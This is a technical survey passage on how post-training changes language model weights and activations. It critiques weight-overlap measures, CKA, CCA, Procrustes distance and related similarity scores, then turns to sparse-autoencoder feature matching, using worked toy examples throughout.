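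Zhu and colleagues also altered the weight geometry directly in layers 20 and 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base. They multiplied the value matrix W_v and the output matrix W_o, which determine what an attention head copies, by the same rotation R. Because RRᵀ is the identity, the rotations cancel and the network's function stays the same. In layer 20 they also reordered the heads. They then ran reinforcement learning and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an unmodified run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others.

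Zhu and colleagues take this as strong causal evidence that pretrained geometry determines where updates land. The experiment certainly shows that the positions depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. But rotating a matrix in this way preserves its singular values and rotates its singular directions with it, while changing which individual entries are large or small. Both bfloat16 rounding and the Adam optimiser act on individual entries. Reordering heads can lower the overlap even if training changes the same heads, simply because they are now stored in different positions. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the influence of the strongest directions from these simpler causes. It does show that the overlap of changed positions can disappear when the starting computation is identical.

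### Do separate runs change the same weights?

Jaccard overlap is the usual measure of shared location between two runs. It is the number of positions that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one run changed.

Two unrelated runs will still overlap. If one changes a share p of the weights and the other a share q, at independent random positions, then a share pq changes in both and p + q − pq in at least one. The expected overlap is about

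pq / (p + q − pq).

With p = q = 0.6, this is 0.36 / 0.84, or about 0.43, so an overlap of 0.43 would be no evidence of agreement.

Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. In the 13th block, the average overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. If two runs each change 60% of the weights and their overlap is 0.58, about 73% of the positions changed in one run also change in the other, compared with 60% by chance. For two runs that differed only in their random seed, Mukherjee and colleagues reported that 60.5% of the positions changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% by chance.

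The chance formula assumes that every weight is equally likely to change, but rounding makes that false. In an invented example, half the weights are small and change with probability 0.9, while the other half are large and change with probability 0.3. Each run still changes 60% of the weights. Even if the runs have nothing else in common, 45% of the weights will change in both runs and 75% in at least one, so the overlap will be 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. Weight size alone could therefore account for an overlap as high as the measured one. A fairer baseline would shuffle positions only among weights of similar size.

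Zhu and colleagues found that the shared changes form stripes, along rows in the matrices that feed attention and along columns in the attention output matrix. The stripes were visible early in training and persisted as more weights changed. Rounding would explain them only if the small weights also formed stripes.

### Same positions, different directions

Wu and colleagues compared the weight updates in two pairs of RLVR models and found cosine similarities near zero in almost every layer. Such updates can still overlap heavily in which weights they change, because overlap ignores the sign and size of each change. If one run changes four weights by (+1, +1, 0, 0) and another by (+1, −1, 0, 0), their Jaccard overlap is 1 and their cosine is 0.

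Merging two RLVR models also lowered their accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, whereas merging two SFT models raised it. Wu and colleagues conclude that independent runs strengthen different circuits for the same task, but a comparison of weights is not enough to support that conclusion. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all pairs of random vectors have a cosine close to zero, and the tail of an update can keep the cosine low even when the leading parts match. Suppose two updates shared an identical leading part with 9% of each update's squared norm and were orthogonal elsewhere. Their cosine would be only 0.09, even though the shared part might account for most of the improvement in reasoning.

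Small cosines can still be informative with a proper baseline. Qi and colleagues compared SFT updates with those from the reinforcement learning or preference training that followed, looking only at how each update remixed the original singular directions. They tested each cosine against random updates to matrices of the same shape. Of twelve cases, six were significantly negative, meaning the later stage slightly reversed what SFT had done. Three were weakly positive, and three were indistinguishable from chance.

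### Which computation the changed weights serve

Qi and colleagues also tried to connect the geometry of weight updates with the model's behaviour. They split each update into three parts. The first changes the strength of existing links between singular input and output directions, the second links those directions in new combinations, and the third uses directions outside the original set. They added each part separately to the starting model and tested the resulting models on mathematics problems.

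Leaving out the changes in strength lowered scores by at most 4.3 points in 24 of 25 cases. But in most of those cases, these changes made up no more than about 1% of the update's squared size, and removing a random piece of the same size also made little difference. The exception was a small model trained with SFT to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Its score fell by 20.3 points and it began to repeat itself, writing "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer instead of 46.

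The other two parts were often interchangeable. Reinforcement learning raised MiMo-7B-Base's score from 9.6 to 49.7. The new combinations alone raised it to 36.8, and the outside directions alone to 39.9. Either part therefore produces most of the gain, even though the two are orthogonal. It is unclear from their geometry whether both work by the same computation.

The toy network shows why measurements of a single matrix cannot settle that question. Changes A and B both turn the readout by 90 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with a rank-one weight delta and zero spectral drift. The original computation persists in A but not in B, because A also swaps the hidden coordinates. Change C preserves the computation too, although the spectral drift of its first matrix is 4/√2, or about 283%. The effect of a changed weight depends on the activations that reach it and on how later components use the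 result.

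## Similarity scores computed on activations

Researchers measure how a training stage changed a model's activations by running the checkpoints from before and after it on the same text and comparing the resulting vectors. They must choose the prompts, the layer and the token positions to record, and whether to average the vectors over positions (mean pooling).

Stacking the recorded vectors gives two matrices, X for the earlier checkpoint and Y for the later one. Each row corresponds to an input and each column to a dimension of the activations. Most scores then require centring, which means subtracting each column's average from its entries. The score is a single number computed from the two matrices, and repeating the calculation at every layer gives a curve of score against depth.

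Both checkpoints have to be run on identical text. If each generated its own answer, the activations would differ partly because the text differed. Studies also vary in how they handle token positions. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, average over all the tokens of a prompt. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, uses only the last token of the prompt, and *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) gives every token position its own row in the activation matrix.

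### Centered kernel alignment

CKA is the most common score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Instead of matching neurons, it compares how each network arranges the inputs. For each checkpoint, one makes a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs' activation vectors. With centred activations, the tables are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine of the angle between them, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, if one treats each table as a single long vector:

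CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖_F ‖L‖_F) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The second form gives the same value and is quicker to compute when there are more inputs than dimensions. A score of 1 means the tables are proportional. Rotating all of a checkpoint's vectors together doesn't change its table, so CKA doesn't change either.

CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most. Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the variances of the principal components of the two sets of activations, and let rᵢⱼ be the correlation between component i of one and component j of the other. Then

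CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼrᵢⱼ² / (√(Σᵢλᵢ²) · √(Σⱼμⱼ²)).

Suppose one component of the activations has a variance of 100 and fifty others have a variance of 1 each. If training replaced only the fifty small components with unrelated values of the same variance, CKA would still be 10,000/10,050, or about 0.995. Kornblith and colleagues defend giving high-variance components more weight because independently trained networks develop similar ones. This weighting is less clearly an advantage for comparing successive checkpoints, because a training stage may change a direction that matters but has little variance.

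CKA scores from different papers are not always comparable. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) uses 12 names to distinguish the variants of CKA in five code packages, and reports that the variants gave widely different scores on the same data. One variant returns the arccosine of the usual score, so identical activations score 0 instead of 1. The standard estimator also tends to give scores that are too high when there are few inputs.

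### Procrustes distance, canonical correlation and neighbours

Orthogonal Procrustes distance deals with rotation more directly. It rotates or reflects one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining distance:

min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖_F = √(‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*),

where Q is any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

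Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of activation matrix X and a weighted sum of the columns of activation matrix Y that correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The similarity score is usually the average of these correlations or of their squares. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) explains that CCA is useful because it can find structure that trained networks share, even though they seem to reach distinct solutions whose individual units rarely match.

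*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as very similar to CCA with added eigenvalue terms, which are the variances in the formula above. CCA lacks these terms, so it weights every component equally. In the example with fifty replaced components, CCA's average squared correlation would be 1/51, or about 0.02, while CKA is 0.995.

Kornblith and colleagues pointed out that CCA scores don't change under any invertible linear map, so they are uninformative when there are no more inputs than dimensions. With one vector for each of 1,000 prompts and a residual stream of several thousand dimensions, almost any two checkpoints would get a perfect score. The variant SVCCA reduces the problem by first discarding the lowest-variance principal components, usually keeping 99% of the variance.

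Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It builds a table of pairwise similarities for each network, as CKA does, but lets the user choose the similarity measure. It then compares the two tables, typically by rank correlation, so the score depends on whether the pairs come in the same order from most to least similar.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest pairs of inputs. For each input, one finds the k most similar inputs in each checkpoint, calculates the share that the two lists have in common, and averages this share over all inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) prefers this to CKA for comparing different models, because CKA also depends on how dissimilar unrelated inputs are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that stretching distances unevenly while preserving their order can lower CKA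 without changing any neighbours.

The score depends on k, the number of nearest neighbors compared for each input. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that k is usually 10 and that the score rises to 1 automatically as k approaches the size of the set. If k stays at 10 while the set grows, each input's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it, so the score measures agreement at a finer scale.

CKNNA is a version of CKA restricted to neighbours. Shenfeld and colleagues write it as

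CKNNA = Σ αᵢⱼKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ αᵢⱼKᵢⱼ² · Σ αᵢⱼLᵢⱼ²),

where K and L are the centred tables, and αᵢⱼ is 1 if the two inputs are neighbours in both checkpoints and 0 otherwise. When k is large enough to include every pair, this becomes ordinary CKA.

### Direct comparison of checkpoints

Since successive checkpoints share coordinates, unlike independently trained networks, researchers can also compare their vectors without any alignment. Zhao and colleagues use two such measures:

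per-prompt cosine = average over i of cos(xᵢ, yᵢ)

mean shift = ‖average of yᵢ − average of xᵢ‖,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the uncentred vectors for prompt i.

The mean shift can detect a uniform shift in the activations, which CKA removes by centring them. If SFT added the same vector to the activations for every prompt, the mean shift would equal that vector's length, while CKA would stay at 1. But the mean shift is zero whenever the average activation stays the same, even if the activations for every prompt have changed.

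Cosine similarity can stay high even when training changes the activations substantially, because transformer activations usually have a large component in common. Two unrelated states from the same layer often have a cosine above 0.5, according to Mitra and Kumar (2026) in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*. If the common component accounts for 90% of each vector's squared length, the cosine will still be about 0.9 after training has replaced everything specific to the prompt.

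A low cosine is therefore more informative than a high one, though it still doesn't show that information has disappeared. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. On 400 prompts, the average cosine in the final layer was only 0.489. Newly trained probes still separated mathematics problems from factual questions perfectly, but the average cosine between the old and new separating directions was about 0.45. The probes' success is weak evidence about reasoning, since a classifier using only the words of the prompts was 96% accurate. Nabi did not train the later checkpoint, so the drift may include the effects of other training.

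### What each score ignores

The table shows which changes to one checkpoint's activations leave each score the same. Most entries follow Klabunde and colleagues. The RSA row is for Euclidean distances and a rank correlation, and the rows for nearest neighbours and CKNNA are for neighbours determined by cosine similarity.

| Score | Rotation, reflection or reordering | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Shift by a constant vector |
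|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes, unless centred first |
| CCA | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| RSA | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| CKNNA | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Per-prompt cosine | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Mean shift | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

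The toy network shows what these properties mean in practice. Because its hidden coordinates are independent and have unit variance, CKA under the fivefold enlargement of change C is

(1² + 5²) / (√(1² + 1²) · √(1⁴ + 5⁴)) = 26 / (√2 · √626) ≈ 0.735.

The other scores are just as easy to calculate for a large number of inputs. Here the Procrustes distance is the root mean square per input, and the cosine is for normally distributed inputs with a mean of zero.

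| Version | CKA | Procrustes distance | CCA | Per-prompt cosine | Does the computation persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A: swap coordinates and readout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Change B: read the other coordinate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Change C: enlarge the unread coordinate | 0.735 | 4 | 1 | 0.88 | Yes |

Every score necessarily shows no change for B, the only change that alters the network's function, because B affects only the readout. Changes A and C preserve the function but can look large. Direct cosine falls to zero for A, and CKA falls to 0.735 for C.

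Comparing the output instead of the hidden state would reveal change B. The output was x1 and is now x2, so the CKA between the old and new outputs is 0. In a transformer, a component that starts reading a different direction will also alter the activations of later layers, but the change may be hard to detect if the component's output is a small part of the residual stream.

### Pooling and prompt length

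Mean pooling can make the cosine depend on the length of the text. Mitra and Kumar model each token's activation as a common vector μ plus independent noise of variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Averaging over n tokens preserves μ but shrinks the noise. For two unrelated texts of length n, the expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + ρ/n), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖².

The simulation used 4,096 dimensions, a common vector of length 10 and unit noise, so ρ is about 41. The formula gives a cosine of about 0.20 for texts of 10 tokens, 0.71 for 100 tokens and 0.96 for 1,000 tokens, even though the texts share only μ.

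This artefact can reverse a conclusion. Mitra and Kumar examined earlier claims that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. In four code models, differences in length alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in apparent closeness to Python. When they switched from mean-pooled cosine to token-level CKA in CodeLlama-7B, the relationship with length changed sign. (They attribute this partly to CKA being invariant to any invertible linear map, but that is a mistake. Change C is such a map.)

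The problem is milder when two checkpoints are run on the same prompt, because the number of tokens is the same for both. But if training changes each token's activation roughly independently, averaging will still make longer prompts look better preserved. A pooled cosine from short chat messages is therefore not comparable with one from long textbook passages.

Pooling also dilutes changes at particular positions. In a prompt of 200 tokens, a change at the last token alone moves the average by 1/200 as much. The model starts to predict its answer at the last token, so post-training could plausibly affect that token more than the rest. Giving each token its own row avoids pooling, which is easy with checkpoints because the positions already match.

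### SFT and the final layers

Zhao and colleagues compared the base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used mean-pooled activations and up to 1,000 prompts from each of seven datasets. In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The mean shift was below 1 for most of the network but passed 12 within the last five layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly restructures the final layers and leaves the middle ones stable.

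The curves are weaker evidence for this than they look. A difference in the residual stream at the last layer may have begun in a much earlier layer. Activations also become much larger near the end of the network in both the base and SFT models, and the mean shift is not adjusted for size, so the same relative change would produce a larger shift in a late layer. It is also hard to judge whether a fall from 0.98 to 0.94 is large or small without knowing how much an unimportant change would lower the score.

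Changes in the weights provide some independent support. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-13B themselves, the change in attention weights rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. Yet the layers that changed most were not the most useful ones to train. On OLMo2-1B, training adapters in only the top fifth of the layers gave a score of 13.5% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 19% for adapters in every layer. On OLMo2-7B, training adapters in a single segment of layers away from both ends gave 37.5%, compared with 28% for all layers.

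A small change in activations isn't necessarily better. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning changed the activations of reward models, which score other models' answers, relative to their Llama-8B base. A penalty for drifting from the base reduced the change, but the strongest penalty also kept the model from learning the task well. The best checkpoint had changed a moderate amount.

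### Reinforcement learning and tool hallucination

The choice of prompts can change the shape of a similarity curve. In *PRISM* (2026), for example, midtraining lowered one Llama model's CKA most on ordinary web text, while another model's lowest score was on mathematics prompts.

Prompt choice is central to *The Reasoning Trap*, in which Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied tool hallucination, where a model invents a tool it doesn't have or misuses an irrelevant one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning in two separate runs, one on grade-school mathematics and one on synthetic tasks that require tools. Tool hallucination increased in both. In the tool-use run, the rate on questions with no available tool rose from 34.8% to 90.2%.

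After the mathematics run, CKA between the trained and original models was above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics prompts, but below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool prompts. Yin and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the model's tool representations and suggest that training on one kind of task damaged the representations used for another.

But the prompts could account for much of this gap, because CKA measures a disturbance relative to how much the activations vary between prompts. Suppose this variation has variance s in every direction, and training adds an unrelated disturbance with variance v in every direction. With enough inputs, CKA is then s/(s + v). If v is 0.1, CKA is 0.91 when s is 1, but 0.75 when s is 0.3. Many of the benchmark's tool prompts ask the model to look something up with a named tool, so their activations may well vary less. Reporting the size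 of the change alongside CKA would help distinguish a larger disturbance from a narrower set of prompts.

In the tool-use run, by contrast, CKA on tool prompts fell smoothly with depth in the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and was slightly lower for MLPs than for attention. Yin and colleagues infer that the change was spread across the network rather than confined to a few heads or layers, and that training may have affected MLPs somewhat more. However, attention and MLPs both read a residual stream that had already changed, so lower similarity in a component's output doesn't show that its own weights changed more.

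In a second comparison from the same run, which included mathematics prompts, Yin and colleagues describe a sharp drop in similarity to about 0.86–0.88 in the first few layers on both kinds of prompt. This drop is hard to reconcile with the smooth decline they report for tool prompts in the first comparison. It also shows that reinforcement learning does not always preserve activations better on its own training domain.

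These results also do not establish that the drift causes the hallucinations. Yin and colleagues trained another model on the same tool tasks without requiring it to reason first, and its hallucination rate rose only to 41.4%. If CKA fell just as far in that model, the drift would be a poor explanation for the jump to 90.2%.

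## Whether activation similarity tracks what the network computes

As the toy network showed, a similarity score can fall while behaviour stays the same, or stay high while behaviour changes. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes that a good measure should be sensitive, so that it responds to changes that affect what the network does, and specific, so that it doesn't respond to changes that have no such effect.

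### Testing the scores against behaviour

Ding and colleagues compared CKA, Procrustes distance and several versions of CCA. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) was the best of the CCA versions. It gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations.

One test of specificity compared pairs of BERT models (BERT is an early transformer language model) that differed only in their random seed. Corresponding layers should be similar, but measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. CKA did much better, and Procrustes was in between.

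To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained probes on the remaining components to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between models trained from different seeds. A baseline like this is necessary because, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out, CKA values have no intuitive meaning.

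| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80%, and guessing would give 50%, so more than half of the usable information about sentiment had been lost before CKA showed a change.

The reason is easiest to see when two sets of activations differ only in their singular values, sᵢ for one and tᵢ for the other. Then

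squared Procrustes distance = Σ(sᵢ − tᵢ)²

CKA = Σsᵢ²tᵢ² / √(Σsᵢ⁴ · Σtᵢ⁴).

CKA weights each component by the fourth power of its strength, so a component ten times as strong as another counts 10,000 times as much. In the earlier example, training replaced fifty small components and CKA barely changed, but the squared Procrustes distance is 0.67 out of a possible 2 when both sets of activations are scaled to the same total size.

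The main benchmark used rank correlation to test whether pairs of representations that were further apart also differed more in behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by distance and ranking them by difference in behaviour gave the same order.

| What varied between models | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe accuracy on sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
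| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe accuracy on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was never far behind the best score, which is why Ding and colleagues favoured it. The third row is closest to a comparison of training stages because it uses 100 models fine-tuned from one pretrained BERT. Activations on ordinary sentence pairs gave some indication of how these models would do on unusual ones. None of the scores was very useful in the last two rows.

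The first two rows measure behaviour with a newly trained probe, and the other three use the model's own classifier. The lower correlations may be partly due to that difference, although the models in the first two rows also varied much more.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests compare the measures' scores with differences in the models' predictions. The other four use differences known in advance, such as whether a model was trained on true or random labels. No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes was consistently in the top half.

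Although CKA ranked first for language, it did not consistently track differences in model outputs. In one set of BERT models, it had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in predicted probabilities but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. A more direct test of mechanisms used training data with planted shortcuts that indicated the correct label with varying reliability, so that some models learned to rely on them and others didn't. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of these groups, CKA scored 1.00 for an image network but 0.38 for BERT, and none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 on BERT.

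Preprocessing also affected the scores. Two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale the activations to a standard size scored 0.49 and 0.86 at detecting random-label training in BERT.

The rankings these benchmarks produced are now mainly of historical interest. The largest language model in *ReSi* had 1.7 billion weights, all the models were classifiers, and neither benchmark compared successive training stages of one model. More recent work focuses on what a given score logically implies.

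### Moving CKA without changing behaviour

Large changes in CKA can be harmless. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, start with a centred set of activation vectors. They leave a share ρ of the vectors, the set S, where they are, and move all the others a distance c in the same direction. If ρ is at most one half, then as c grows, the CKA between the original and altered sets approaches

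(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖average of S‖² / average of ‖x‖²) · √D,

where D is the participation ratio, roughly the number of dimensions that hold much of the variance. The move creates one direction with enormous variance, and that direction then determines nearly the whole score.

The set S can be a single vector. CKA ignores a shift of the whole set, so moving every vector but one has the same effect on it as moving that one in the opposite direction. With 1,000 vectors of equal length and D = 100, the limit is 10/999, or about 0.01, even though 999 of the vectors are unchanged.

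If activations change in a direction orthogonal to the next layer's weights, that layer's output won't change. This is less likely to hold exactly in a transformer, because if one component of a vector is huge, a layer that normalises its input would shrink all the others.

Davari and colleagues took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and moved some of its last hidden layer's activations in a direction that kept the classes separate. The CKA similarity between the original and altered activations fell almost to zero, although a single linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both. Moving only one of 10,000 points could also lower CKA, but that point had to move much further.

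They also retrained the network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while still imitating its original outputs. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they raised all the scores and 85.4% after they lowered them. They could also make a grid of the scores look like a Christmas tree. In the network with raised scores, retraining moved the activations for a group of images from one class far from the rest, much as in the theorem, although the training objective didn't specify this.

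This shows what is possible when someone tries to change the score. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. But outliers do occur naturally. They cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. When comparing checkpoints, a simple precaution is to recompute the score without the prompts that have the largest activations.

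### What limits the freedom to recode

If real networks varied as much as the theorem by Braun and colleagues allows, activation similarity would be nearly worthless as evidence about computation. Braun and colleagues therefore asked what might restrict that variation.

Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Input noise affects the output only through the product W₂W₁, which can stay the same while the hidden state changes. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise and P training examples, the expected loss is

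(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant) / 2P,

where the columns of X are the inputs. Errors in the readout W₂ do more damage when the hidden activations W₁X are large, and errors in W₁ do more damage when the readout is large. The most robust networks keep the sum of the two squared sizes as small as possible. The training data then fix all the dot products between hidden states, and the only remaining freedom is to rotate or reflect the hidden space.

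Suppose each readout weight in the toy network has independent noise of variance v. The noise adds 2v to the expected squared error of the original network, and the same amount after change A or B. After change C, which enlarges the unread coordinate fivefold, it adds (1 + 25)v = 26v. Pressure towards robustness would therefore discourage C, but not B, in which the network reads the other coordinate.

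The same pattern appeared in small nonlinear networks trained on handwritten digits. Braun and colleagues added idle neurons, or duplicated or rescaled existing ones, without changing the output. The altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise disturbed their weights. Methods that favour small weights may push ordinary training toward networks that tolerate such noise better, but Braun and colleagues warn against assuming so without evidence.

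Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, are more optimistic. They consider two networks whose activations are the same up to a linear map and a shift at two adjacent layers. If the task requires at least m units with a real nonlinear effect, and the layer has d units, then at least m/d of the individual units must also match, apart from rescaling. They conclude that the choice of similarity metric matters little for networks with few spare units and hard tasks. The guarantee could be weak in a large model. If a task needed 500 of a layer's 10,000 units, the guarantee would cover only 5% of them.

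Similar outputs constrain activations less than one might expect. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies models that give each token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation vector and g(y) is a vector for the token. Language models have this form. If two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map relates their final activations.

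But a very small KL divergence between the two models' probabilities doesn't ensure that their activations are linearly related. The proof rearranges the clusters of activations that favour different tokens, together with the matching token vectors, and then lengthens the token vectors. Both models become almost certain of the same token, so the divergence approaches zero, yet no linear map relates their activations. Training that starts from the old model's weights seems unlikely to cause such a rearrangement, but a penalty that keeps the output probabilities close to the old ones doesn't by itself guarantee similar activations.

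### Two meanings of "function"

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity implies functional similarity. Braun and colleagues show that networks with the same representation can have different functions. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because the two groups define the terms differently.

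Almudévar and Ortega call two hidden states Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a target Y if neither contains information about Y that the other lacks:

I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0,

where I is conditional mutual information. The hidden states are representationally similar if the same holds with the input X in place of Y. Any target that depends only on the input contains no information beyond it. So if Z₂ adds nothing to Z₁ about the input, it adds nothing about the target either. The converse fails because two networks can keep everything relevant to a task and discard different irrelevant details.

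Because mutual information counts anything that an unlimited decoder could extract, the paper also proves a version for a restricted family of predictors, such as linear ones, provided that applying two allowed maps in succession gives another allowed map. Two hidden states can be dissimilar for linear predictors but equivalent for more flexible ones.

| | Similar representations | Same function | Readout | Verdict on change B |
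|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | The inputs' hidden states have the same dot products | The networks give the same outputs | The network's own | Function changed |
| Almudévar and Ortega | Neither hidden state has information about the input that the other lacks | Neither hidden state has information about the target that the other lacks | Refitted | Function unchanged |

Change B leaves the hidden state as (x1, x2), so a new readout could still recover x1, but the network's own readout now returns x2. Mechanism persistence concerns how the model produces its output, so the relevant definition is the one that keeps the network's own readout.

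Almudévar and Ortega tested their result on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks, none of them transformers. They joined the front of one network to the back of another through a trained connecting layer, which lets the second network's readout adapt. The better the two layers predicted each other's activations, the more likely the joined network was to keep at least 95% of its accuracy, with the chance approaching 100%. Many pairs with dissimilar activations also kept that much accuracy. In the simpler networks, CKA closely followed the mutual-prediction score, with an R² of 0.937.

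### What a high score guarantees between stages

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA itself involves refitted readouts. Suppose we assign each prompt a random target value and fit a linear readout separately to each of two checkpoints, with a penalty on large readout weights. The average agreement between the two readouts over many sets of targets, suitably normalised, is exactly the CKA score. A high score therefore limits how much linearly decodable information can have changed on average, but it is weak evidence about any one property because the penalty favours high-variance directions.

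Harvey and colleagues also prove that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between the refitted readouts. A bound for any particular readout follows from simple algebra. Let X and Y be the earlier and later activations, Q the best rotation, and δ the root-mean-square distance per prompt that remains after rotation. For any linear readout w of the earlier checkpoint, the rotated readout Qᵀw can be applied to the later one. The difference between their readings is

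Xw − YQᵀw = (XQ − Y)Qᵀw,

which has a root mean square of at most δ‖w‖. For a readout of length 1 whose values have a standard deviation of 1, a δ of 0.1 limits the change to a tenth of a standard deviation. In the fifty-component example δ is 10, so the bound is useless for the small components. If a direct comparison without rotation gives a small δ, the same bound holds for the old readout exactly as it was.

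None of these bounds shows which readout the later checkpoint uses. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that a difference in outputs implies a difference in activations at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains it. Similarity can therefore be high at layer 20 even if layers 21 onwards use the same information very differently. Experiments that swap parts between checkpoints suggest that post-training does make such changes.

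Comparing every layer and the outputs would catch many of these changes, but it would miss one like change B on prompts where x1 and x2 always agree.

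## Matching features with sparse dictionaries

A similarity score gives one number for a whole layer, so it cannot show which of the layer's features changed. A sparse dictionary approximates each of the layer's activation vectors as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, chosen from a set that is usually much larger than the layer's number of dimensions. Each direction is a candidate feature, and researchers can check whether a later checkpoint still uses it and on which inputs.

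The usual way to learn a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This small network has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds up the active features' directions:

f(x) = σ(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b_d

Here x is an activation vector, fⱼ(x) is the activity of feature j, dⱼ is its direction, and σ sets negative values to zero. The language model stays frozen while the SAE trains on its activations, often from billions of tokens. Training minimises

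‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(x)‖dⱼ‖,

so the SAE has to reconstruct the activations while keeping total activity low. The second term is called the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE drops it and keeps only the k most active features for each token. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active. Neither version of the objective depends on what the model goes on to do with the activations.

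### Applying the base dictionary to a later checkpoint

The cheapest comparison is to train one SAE on the base model and run it, unchanged, on the later checkpoint. If post-training has introduced directions that the dictionary lacks, the reconstruction should get worse. One measure of this is unexplained variance, the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. Another is recovered loss, for which the researcher replaces the activations with their reconstructions and lets the model finish its computation:

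recovered loss = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model).

L_model is the model's normal next-token loss, L_SAE is its loss when the reconstructions replace the activations, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace them.

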